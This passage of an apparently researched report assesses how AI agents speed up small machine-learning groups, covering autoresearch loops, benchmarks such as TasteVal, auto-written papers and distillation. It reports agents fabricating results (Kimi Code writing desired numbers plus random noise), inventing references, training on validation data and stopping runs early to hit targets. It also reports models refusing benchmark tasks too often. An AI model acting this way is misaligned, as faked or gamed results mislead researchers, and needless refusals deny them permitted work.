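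How much time an agent saves depends largely on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a researcher four hours by hand, and writing instructions for the agent takes half an hour. The agent succeeds half the time, and when it fails the researcher does the task from scratch. If the researcher needs an hour to find out whether the agent succeeded, the average time is 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.5 hours, a saving of one eighth. If a script checks the result instead, the average falls to 2.5 hours. With an hour of manual checking but a 90% success rate, the average is 1.9 hours. An agent may therefore save much time only on tasks far shorter than its 50% horizon. These figures also overstate the savings, because they assume that the researcher catches every failure.

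*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made coding more productive, but the gains did not fully carry over into more software. Code reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. A small research group with no formal review would avoid some of this delay, but it would also miss some errors that reviewers would catch.

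Figures from real work inside AI companies suggest a large gap between benchmarks and practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) compared horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's tasks with horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's for comparable models. Naam's figures imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam discusses the objection that some of the staff's tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the models look worse than they are, but this probably doesn't explain all of a 33-fold difference.

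Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work are closer to a small group's situation. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two top public models and four others, and all six fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee. Such a model can still save its user a good deal of time, but someone has to supervise it.

### Evidence on academic and independent researchers

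No trial or survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to study academic and independent machine-learning researchers separately. METR's survey includes academics and PhD students, but its medians combine them with software engineers, founders and others. The other studies of academics cover different fields or science as a whole.

The most informative study is a randomised trial in social science, reported in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026). In the trial, 400 researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents received Claude Code free for two months. Over half a year, they began 14% more empirical projects than a control group but did not submit or post more papers. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it had no commercial reason to understate the effect on papers.

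Six months may be too short for a new project to become a paper, especially in social science. AI use also differed only modestly between the groups. For example, 42% of those with free access used AI for data analysis, compared with 35% of the control group. The trial is therefore better evidence of what happens when people who had not sought out an agent are offered one than of how much an enthusiastic user gains. Researchers who had adopted agents on their own produced more than those who had not, but they may have been more productive to begin with.

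Surveys of scientists give higher figures. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists for Google. They reported saving nearly seven hours a week and spending most of that time on more research. At that rate, someone who works 40 hours a week would do about 47 hours' worth of work, or roughly 1.2 times as much. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a substantial need to verify AI output.

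Much of this use involves little programming. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied 1,819 academic scientists who used ChatGPT and found that reading and writing made up over half of the average user's scientific messages. The scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the task needed more expertise.

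METR's developer trials probably understate how much AI speeds up coding for a small machine-learning group. The first used old models and developers who knew their projects deeply, and the second was missing many of the tasks that AI helps with most. Machine-learning researchers often write new, short-lived code, and they can check much of it by running it and looking at the loss or a benchmark score. The social-science trial may also understate the gain, because its participants had been slow to adopt agents and coding is probably a smaller part of their work than it is in machine learning.

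Surveys and transcripts, by contrast, probably overstate the speed-up, because enthusiasts are more likely to answer a survey and transcripts cover only the work for which people chose to use an agent. Machine-learning researchers also spend time waiting for training runs, which faster coding does not shorten. On this evidence, an increase in the group's total research output to between 1.2 and 2 times its previous level seems more plausible than the threefold speed-up that METR's respondents reported, but nobody has measured the change in output directly.

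### How much a newer model adds

Unlike these studies, one small experiment measures what a group would lose by falling back on an older model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

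That is a large difference for two models released about four months apart, and a small machine-learning group might have a task like this one. If the result were typical, using models even a few months older would cut the group's speed on such work by almost half. But agents are particularly well suited to this task because the script's running time is easy to measure. The comparison may also exaggerate the difference in general speed. Improvements to a script usually get harder to find over time, so the participants with Opus 4.6 may have gained very little in their last hours. In that case a slightly better model could save several hours while producing a script that runs only slightly faster.

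## Agents that run machine-learning experiments

In an experiment loop, a coding agent repeatedly changes training code, runs it, measures the result, and keeps or drops the change. The agent also decides what to try next, whereas a researcher who asks an agent to reproduce a paper still makes that decision. The agent can do this hundreds of times, and the researcher may see only the log the next morning. A small outside group could use loops to run experiments on chips that would otherwise sit idle at night. The benefit depends on how often the agent's changes work and how many of the measured improvements are real.

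### Karpathy's autoresearch

The best-known public loop is *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026). Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released it in March 2026 while working independently. Its agent tries to improve the pretraining of a small language model on a single chip. The training code is a simplified version of *nanochat* (Karpathy, 2025), a compact program for building a chatbot from scratch.

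The set-up has three files. The first, program.md, contains plain-language instructions that the human writes and refines. The second, train.py, contains the model, the training loop and the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters). The agent may change anything in this file, including the number of layers and the batch size (the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment). The third, prepare.py, downloads the data and measures the result. The agent may not edit this file, so it cannot raise its score by changing the test.

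For each trial, the agent edits train.py and trains the model for exactly five minutes, not counting start-up. The program then scores the model on validation text that was not in its training data. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the change and builds on it. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version. According to Karpathy's launch post, which Garry's List quotes, the agent saves each improvement as a new version of the file, so a person can follow the sequence afterwards. The loop runs about 12 trials an hour, or 100 in a night.

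The score is in bits per byte. For each token of the validation text, the model gives the correct token some probability p, and that token costs −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 costs one bit, and a token with probability 1/8 costs three. The score is the total cost divided by B, the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = −(1/B) × Σ log₂ p

For example, a model that assigns probability 1/8 to a four-byte token scores 3 bits / 4 bytes = 0.75 bits per byte on that token. Lower scores are better. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens allows a fair comparison between models that split text into tokens differently. The five-minute limit also makes trials comparable, but only on the same hardware, because a faster chip processes more text in that time.

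*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy left an agent running for two days, during which it made about 700 trials and found about 20 changes that helped. According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, the run used a private version of autoresearch on a 12-layer model. When Karpathy then applied the changes to a 24-layer model, the time needed to train it to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours on eight H100 chips.

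### What the 11% saving is worth

About one trial in 35 produced a change worth keeping. Together, the 20 changes cut training time by 13 minutes, or 11%. If they contributed equally, each cut it by about 0.6%. Few researchers would test 35 ideas by hand for a gain of that size, so the agent probably did work that nobody would have done otherwise.

The example group could afford such a search. At $3.39 per chip-hour, two days cost about $160 on one chip and $1,300 on all eight. The agent session described earlier cost $8 for 100 steps, or 8 cents a step. If each trial takes five steps, 700 trials add about $280 in API fees, for a total of at most about $1,600. But saving 13 minutes on the eight-chip server is worth only about $6 per training run. The group would have to train the same model more than 250 times to recover $1,600, so the search makes sense only if the changes also help with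 other models.

The transfer from 12 to 24 layers is encouraging because it means the changes did not depend on peculiarities of the smaller model. Karpathy also trained the improved model five times, and its average score was well above the GPT-2 threshold. However, a model that costs about $50 to train is still tiny. Karpathy acknowledged that the same work is much more complex at a frontier lab, whose training code is far longer than autoresearch's 630 lines. He proposes that agents tune small models and that labs test the most promising ideas at increasingly large scales. A small group can use agents to tune small models, but it cannot run the largest tests.

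Some of the changes also corrected oversights in nanochat. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions a missing scaling factor in the attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. It also mentions parameters that lacked regularisation, a restraint on extreme values. These corrections would not help a developer who had not made the same mistakes.

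People found a larger improvement than the agent did. A few days before the agent's record, switching to a different training dataset had cut the time by 27%, from 2.76 to 2.02 hours. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success, and another contributor found that this one worked. An agent in the published version of autoresearch could not have found it, because the rules do not let the agent change the data. Apidog, a software company, lists a later record of 1.65 hours that also used changes from autoresearch.

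Kahn reports that some critics saw little new in the method, because AutoML, a family of techniques that large companies have used for years, also searches automatically for better model designs and settings. Karpathy replied that the older searches were far weaker, since a language model can write arbitrary code, learn from earlier trials and look things up online. Those abilities are a real difference, but measuring how much they contributed to the 11% would require running both methods for the same number of trials on the same code.

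Agents have gained less on code that people had already optimised heavily. In the nanoGPT runs that cost up to $10,000 each, the agents started from the contest's March 2026 record of about 86 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 cut the time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%. Human contributors need very roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% cut, so the agents were no cheaper than people. But most of the money went on 32 chips that ran continuously. A different set-up would have cost much less, but it probably would not have found many more improvements.

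### Agents that write whole papers

Most benchmarks of automated machine-learning research also give the agent a fixed task. MLE-bench uses 75 data-science competitions, RE-Bench compares agents with human experts on seven open-ended problems, and PaperBench asks agents to replicate 20 published papers. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only a topic. Each agent had to find an idea, plan and run the experiments, and write a paper.

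Claude Code with Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and Moonshot's Kimi Code with K2.5 each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer-science topics, eight of which needed a GPU. The 117 papers cost about $1,000 in total, or $9 each.

An automated reviewer that saw only the manuscripts gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10. That fell between its averages for human submissions that ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted (5.59) and rejected (5.34). Codex's papers averaged 4.93 and Kimi Code's 4.24. But the automated reviewer barely distinguished good papers from bad ones, since its scores for accepted and rejected submissions differed by only 0.25 points, compared with 1.52 points for human reviewers.

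When reviewers could also inspect the code, logs and data, average scores fell to about 4.6 for Claude Code, 4.5 for Codex and 3.4 for Kimi Code. The reviewers were the same three agents, and they differed widely in strictness, with Codex giving an average of 2.9 and Kimi Code 5.7. The exact scores therefore matter less than a manual check, in which two of the human researchers examined each paper and its files. They concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a top venue.

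| Problem | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper does not match its own code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Invented or incorrect references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Too few experiments to support the claims | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Work departs from the experiment plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

In one case, Kimi Code wrote the desired results into its program and produced "measurements" by adding random variation to them. A paper by Claude Code reported tests on 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported only 20. Codex invented much less, partly because it attempted less. For example, one of its studies tested a single model on one small set of images.

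Zhang and colleagues also tested whether better hardware would help by having Codex repeat the eight chip-dependent topics on eight H100s instead of one older workstation card. The average score went from 4.5 to 4.3, and they concluded that the agent was limited by its experiment design rather than by computing power. That seems right for this setting, but Codex planned fewer than six experiments per paper, so it may have had little use for the extra chips. A group whose researchers plan the experiments themselves could still run short of computing power.

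These agents are several versions behind the current ones, and newer models may fabricate less. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work up to June 2026, found similar weaknesses across many systems. Ideas often looked worse once someone had implemented them, and some code ran without errors but implemented the wrong algorithm. Better checking seems to help. *AutoResearch* (2026), which is unrelated to Karpathy's system of almost the same name, had 5 recorded problems in its developers' tests, compared with 11 to 27 for rival systems. One of its ideas raised the score on a retrieval task from 32.84 to 34.69.

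### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well models choose experiments, separately from how well they write code. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, implements it and reports the results. The model then decides what to try next. Each attempt may use one H100 for 40 hours.

The benchmark has eight tasks, including selecting pretraining data, fine-tuning models and making them resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that developers cannot train on them. They recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task with the same coding agent and budget, and the best human attempt became the standard. The experts could not use AI to design experiments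 or interpret results.

The main measure is efficiency with experiment compute. Jaffe and Sherburn take the final score of whichever attempt did worse and measure how much compute the better attempt needed to reach it. If the expert needed 40 chip-hours and the model needed 20, the model is twice as efficient. A second measure compares the final scores after the full budget, on a scale where a deliberately naive solution scores 0 and the best expert's solution scores 1.

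| | Efficiency with experiment compute | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 | 1.14 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.29 | 1.11 |
| Best human expert | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GLM-5.3 (open weights) | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), though its final score was only 14% higher. Late improvements are slow, so a small lead in score can correspond to many hours of work. An average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

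Agents would be much less efficient for a group that lost access to closed models. GLM-5.3 was about a quarter as efficient as Opus 5.5. That is roughly the gap a six-month lag would produce, since the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The loss in final score was much smaller, at 22%, so an open-weight model can still produce useful results for a group willing to wait for them.

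Safeguards already affect this kind of work. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, although leaving that task out for everyone hardly changed the result. Jaffe and Sherburn excluded Claude Fable 5 from the evaluation because it refused too often on most tasks.

The example group would run out of API budget before it ran out of chip-hours. About $180 of the $282 goes on API fees, so $10,000 a month pays for about 55 such projects. They would use 2,200 of the server's roughly 5,800 chip-hours. The group might be able to run more projects on the same budget if one agent both chose and coded the experiments. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs, its API fees fell by about half and its efficiency was nearly the same.

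TasteVal's tasks are easier than much real research because the model can check its progress against a fast and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score from Opus 5.0 on four tasks, its efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop, and the comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, since the experts had seen their scores. Still, the result suggests that agents will help less with research questions that have no agreed measure of success.

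The benchmark also doesn't test the choice of problem, and models seem weaker there. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs. Guessing would give 50%, and another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. *rTaste* (2026) had agents read a recent paper and propose five cheap follow-up experiments. A simulated team of researchers did not, on average, propose measurably better experiments than a single agent using the same model, so running more agents is not an obvious substitute for a person with good judgment.

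*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) gave agents the background to 152 papers that ICLR had selected for oral presentation. The agents often failed to arrive at the key decisions the human researchers had made. This is weaker evidence about quality than TasteVal's measured results, because a different decision is not necessarily worse. But the papers were highly regarded, so an agent that regularly misses their main ideas probably misses some good ones.

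### Why good choices matter more with few chips

A group with few chips cannot test every idea. Suppose that 3 of 100 possible changes would help, but nobody knows which. A large lab that can test all 100 will find all three, whatever order it tests them in. A group that can run only ten tests and picks them at random will find 0.3 on average. If an agent's judgment makes each pick three times as likely to help, the group will find 0.9 on average, while the lab will still find three, but sooner.

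Large labs also have more ideas than they can test, and one of their experiments may occupy thousands of chips. They too benefit from choosing experiments well, so the example does not show that a small group would catch up.

Agents can also save computing power by predicting the results of experiments. A group can then skip experiments whose results can be predicted confidently enough and use the chip-hours on less certain ones. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models the descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with the scores of earlier experiments from the same attempts, and asked them to predict the next score. The best models' errors were about halfway between those from guessing that the score would not change and the minimum that random variation allows.

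TasteVal's efficiency figure measures time on a single chip. An agent that is 2.3 times as efficient reaches a given result in less than half the time, but this does not make eight chips equivalent to 18. Running many chips at once allows more experiments in each round, whereas a longer series on one chip gives the agent more chances to learn from its previous results.

### False gains

A loop that keeps every apparent improvement will keep some that are due only to luck. Suppose all 700 of an agent's changes are useless and the score varies randomly from one run to the next. The first change has a 1/2 chance of beating the original score, the second has a 1/3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on, so the expected number of new records is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701, or about 6. The best of the 700 would typically appear about three standard deviations better than the original. Karpathy's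 agent found about 20 improvements, which is too many for luck alone, and the combined gain held up on a larger model. A few of the 20 may still have contributed nothing.

Random variation can be large compared with the gains that loops find. Before the agent set its record, Karpathy trained the same 24-layer model seven times with identical settings. Its scores on the tests that define GPT-2 level ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three runs fell short of the 0.2565 threshold. Bits per byte varies less, which makes it a better score for a loop, but a 0.6% change is still easy to confuse with noise. In the nanoGPT runs, every apparent improvement from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when the experimenters repeated the measurements.

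Jaffe and Sherburn found that the strongest human experts used their first experiment to measure how much results varied between runs with different random seeds, the numbers that set a run's random choices. These experts later ignored any single-run gain smaller than the usual variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. A group can make up for this by repeating the 30 most promising changes five times each, which would take only 12.5 hours at five minutes a run.

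An agent can also overfit to the score by finding changes that suit the validation text but not new text. TasteVal guards against this by using a second, hidden test set to determine the final result. Many informal uses of loops may lack such a check. Kahn reports that Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran autoresearch overnight on company data and got a 19% improvement from 37 experiments. Before relying on a figure like that, a group should measure it again on data the loop has never used.

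Agents sometimes break the rules. In TasteVal, the most common violation was training on the validation data, which raises the score without making the model better. Jaffe and Sherburn found no violations in the final submissions of the newest models, but they had designed the tasks and instructions to discourage cheating. A small group's improvised loop may be easier to exploit. Some nanoGPT agents saved time by stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target score. The contest's maintainer would have rejected such tricks as too fragile, and estimated that only 50% to 60% of the two best agents' speed-up was worth adopting.

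Another risk is that a group mistakes tuning for discovery. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the final submissions by originality. Submissions from the more efficient attempts mostly combined published techniques, while those from the less efficient attempts mostly adjusted settings in a standard recipe. The classifier found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts did not invent anything either. Of their submissions, 72% combined published techniques, 20% were tuning and 8% modified an existing technique. Perhaps 40 chip-hours leave little room for invention, or these tasks do not require it. Tuning is useful, but a group that wants to publish needs to check for itself whether an idea is new. Among the papers that Zhang and colleagues examined, one closely resembled an existing study of data-cleaning methods that the agent had neither cited nor compared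 with its own work.

Finally, some real gains on a small model disappear or reverse on a larger one. Karpathy had tuned nanochat's batch size, about half a million tokens, on a 12-layer model. A 26-layer model worked better with a million, and the correction helped cut the record from 2.91 to 2.76 hours. Results from the 12-layer model alone would have given an agent no reason to make that change. Five-minute runs also favour changes that help early in training, whether or not the benefit lasts. Because gains on one model may not carry over to another, nanochat accepts only changes that work at every model size. A group that cannot afford large models can at least test a change at several small sizes and look at the trend. If a change saves 4% at 12 layers, 2% at 18 and 1% at 24, the saving would probably disappear well before the sizes that large labs train.

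## Training data generated by frontier models

Besides improving training code, a frontier model (the teacher) can generate training data for a weaker one (the student), a method called distillation. Small groups have used distillation since 2023, sometimes for a few hundred dollars, and mid-sized developers use it on a much larger scale.

### How a teacher's answers become training data

The group collects prompts, which are questions or tasks that exercise the skill the student should learn. It sends them to the teacher and saves the replies. For mathematics, it needs the teacher's reasoning as well as the answer, since a bare number gives the student little to imitate. For a coding agent, it saves a trajectory, the full record of commands, results and edits for a task. It then removes broken, repetitive or very easy examples, and any that overlap with the tests it will use later. Finally,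 it fine-tunes the student to predict the teacher's text token by token, as in pretraining but with far less text.

The choice of prompts matters a great deal. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compared 95 sources of tasks for training coding agents. The student model solved 32% of a sample of problems from SWE-bench Verified after training on the top-ranked source, but none after training on the bottom-ranked one.

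Distillation originally meant training a student model on the teacher's probabilities instead of its text. Suppose the teacher gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them q₁, q₂ and q₃. If the teacher's text contains the first token, ordinary fine-tuning trains the student to reduce −log q₁. Distillation on probabilities reduces −(0.7 log q₁ + 0.2 log q₂ + 0.1 log q₃), so the student also learns how likely the alternatives were. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open language model Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies' APIs don't reveal enough for this. An outside group can do it only with an open-weight teacher.

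A frontier model can also write new tasks for the student or grade the student's own attempts, instead of writing text for it to copy. Grading gives reinforcement learning a score for work that no program can check. The teacher's ability then limits the student less, because a model may recognise a good solution that it could not have produced. However, Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that such grades are unreliable and that the strongest models cost too much to use this way throughout a training run.

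### Early imitation of ChatGPT

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani et al., 2023) showed how cheap the method could be. The Stanford team started with 175 human-written instructions and answers and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. Fine-tuning Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. They also noticed that Alpaca often invented facts, apparently more often than text-davinci-003.

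Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, found that rating a model's answers against ChatGPT's can give a misleading picture of its ability. They fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best fine-tuned model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge and coding, the models did no better than before fine-tuning, and on some they did worse. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy. Starting from a larger base model helped far more than adding examples.

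Imitating one narrow skill worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues trained a student model on about 6,000 generated questions and answers about facts from Wikipedia, and its accuracy on similar questions came close to ChatGPT's.

### Reasoning from 1,000 examples

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, improved its answers by reasoning at length first, but OpenAI did not publish its method. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for the simplest way to get a similar result. The team, mostly from Stanford and the University of Washington, collected 59,029 questions, many from mathematics competitions, and saved the reasoning and answer that a Google Gemini model produced for each. They dropped badly formatted examples and any question that either of two smaller models could solve. From the remaining 24,496, they chose 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long reasoning.

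Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these examples took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. TechSpot put the rental cost at under $50, and it would be about $24 at the median price the example group faces. Fine-tuning raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, from 8 of the 30 problems to 15. When the researchers also made it reason for longer, by adding the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped, it solved 17, compared with 18 for Gemini.

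The $24 excludes most of the work. The team also generated the other 58,000 answers and tried several ways of selecting examples. A model trained on 1,000 randomly chosen examples solved only 11 AIME problems. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours, worth about $1,300, and produced a model that solved 16. The test is too short for that to be a reliable improvement over 15.

The student model improved even though only 53.6% of the 1,000 answers were correct. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the Qwen model's pretraining had already included a great deal of reasoning, and that the examples mainly taught it to use that ability. This would also explain why imitation worked so much better in 2025 than in 2023. Copying the form of ChatGPT's answers gives a student no new facts, but learning to work step by step and check for mistakes can help it do more with what it already knows.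 This explanation also fits Gudibande and colleagues' finding that the base model matters most.

An open-weight model could also serve as the teacher. According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), *s1*'s successor, s1.1, used the same kind of small dataset with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 instead of Gemini, and it performed better than *s1*.

### Coding agents from a non-profit and a consortium

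In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) did something similar for coding agents at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, with 32 chips and a core team of three, plus two advisors. Earlier projects had a program insert bugs into software, then used automated tests to check the teacher's repairs. Building those test systems took a lot of engineering, but SERA doesn't need tests.

The teacher receives a randomly chosen function from a software project and a vague instruction that something nearby needs fixing. It explores the project and changes some code. It then writes a description of the change, in the style of a real request to a project's maintainers. In a second attempt, the teacher sees only this description and tries to reproduce the change. If P₁ is the set of lines changed in the first attempt and P₂ the set changed in the second, the score is

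r = |P₁ ∩ P₂| / |P₁|

For example, if the second attempt reproduces six of ten changed lines, r is 0.6. With up to 7,400 examples, student models trained on attempts with r = 0 did as well as those trained on perfect matches, although the team had expected to keep only high-scoring attempts. Even a failed attempt shows how to read a request, find the relevant code and edit it.

The student, Qwen 3-32B, went from solving 24.4% of SWE-bench Verified to 49.5%. Its teacher, the open-weight GLM-4.6, solved 60.8% under the same limit on text length. Shen and colleagues estimate that beating earlier fully open models takes $2,000 and 40 chip-days, including data and training. Forty chip-days is about five days on an eight-chip server, although training all the parameters of a model this size would barely fit in memory on the example group's hardware.

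*OpenThoughts-Agent* is a larger academic effort, with 50 authors and time on European supercomputers. Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 100,000 trajectories and raised its average over seven benchmarks from 22.8% to 44.8%. The improvement extended, unevenly, to the five benchmarks they had not used while designing the dataset. The score on a test of financial tasks rose from 9.3% to 44%, but the score on a set of programming exercises rose by only 3.5 points.

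Finding a good recipe took far more computing time than using it. Raoof and colleagues ran over 100 experiments to choose among task sources, teachers and filters, and each fine-tuning run took 160 chip-hours. At that rate, the experiments would occupy the example group's server for nearly three months. Small groups can skip much of this work because the team published its data and methods. Large developers rarely publish theirs. The DeepSeek-V4 paper, for example, is more than 50 pages long but has only two paragraphs on training data.

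Surprisingly, the strongest model does not always generate the best training data. GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest model that Raoof and colleagues tried as a teacher, but its student averaged 11.9% on three tests, against about 18% for students of the open-weight GLM-4.7, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. One likely reason is that companies often hide their models' full reasoning, and Shen and colleagues consider that reasoning essential for good data. Lambert also finds that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model. Losing access to closed models might therefore have very little effect on a group's ability to generate training data.

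### What happens as the student gets smaller

DeepSeek tested how well reasoning transfers to models of different sizes. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company fine-tuned six open models on 800,000 examples it had prepared while developing R1, its own reasoning model. The table gives the results for the four Qwen models.

| Model | Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
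| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-parameter student kept most of R1's ability in mathematics at about a twentieth of the size, although the saving in computation is much smaller because R1 uses only 37 billion parameters for any one token. Even the smallest student did fairly well on the easier problems of MATH-500, but its AIME score was little more than a third of R1's. The two smallest students also differed from the others in starting from versions of Qwen specialised in mathematics, which probably helped them on MATH-500 and may have hurt them on the science questions in GPQA.

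Training the student models did not require repeating most of the computation used to train R1. DeepSeek used about 142,000 chip-hours for the reinforcement learning that produced R1 and its predecessor, but only 5,000 to create the fine-tuning data. An outside group with R1's weights could therefore have generated a similar amount of data on eight comparable chips in about a month. Buying the data through an API would cost much more. At roughly 5,000 tokens each, 800,000 examples come to 4 billion tokens, which would cost about $60,000 at Kimi K3's output price and $160,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's. The example group's monthly API budget would buy about 50,000 examples from Fable 5.2, far more than s1 used.

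### How much computing power it saves

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that training on a stronger model's output might let a developer match that model's broad capabilities with several times less computing power, though the evidence is patchy. Without DeepSeek-R1's output, a developer would need several times more pretraining compute to match the GPQA scores of models trained on it, and orders of magnitude more to match their MATH scores. Because the saving varies so much between these two tests, it is not a good guide to general ability. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but its developers had improved other things too, so Epoch treats the factor of six as an upper bound on the saving from using other models' output. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, yet people preferred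 GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

Epoch adds that student models may do well on a few benchmarks and worse elsewhere, especially on tasks that depend on remembering facts. It would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities. Labs may also keep the best teachers private or sell them only to selected customers. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task will probably still need its own reinforcement learning and the infrastructure for it. Epoch guesses that generated data reduces a tenfold disadvantage in computing power but doesn't eliminate it.

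Epoch was considering companies that pretrain large models. A small group does not, so it saves on reinforcement learning and on paying people to write examples, not on pretraining.

### Anthropic's accusation against three Chinese developers

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of secretly using Claude to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that the three companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, breaching its terms of service and its restrictions on use in China. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, which allegedly sought skills in coding and tool use, and over 3.4 million to Moonshot, which allegedly sought similar skills as well as computer vision. It attributes just over 150,000 to DeepSeek, whose alleged uses included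 having Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning. Anthropic also reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Anthropic says it is highly confident in these attributions, but its post includes no response from the companies. Lambert complains in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that Anthropic has disclosed too little for outsiders to judge its claims fully. Lichtenberg (2026), reporting the story for Fortune, places it in a long-running debate over the line between fraud and normal industry practice. Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is legitimate and common when a company applies it to its own models.

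Even if every allegation is true, the effect on the accused companies' models is uncertain. Lambert considers DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, he estimates 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. Epoch's estimate for MiniMax alone is about 100 billion. Both are large compared with the 20 billion tokens of fine-tuning data for Olmo 3, and Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve a model, but he doubts that it was crucial. Data from a strong teacher model sometimes makes a student model worse, and developers have to find out by experiment which data helps. Reinforcement learning, in which the student has to generate its own attempts, also takes up a growing share of the effort.

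*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) similarly concludes that data from frontier models is an efficient way to start developing a model's reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing this data would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent developers more than large technology companies.

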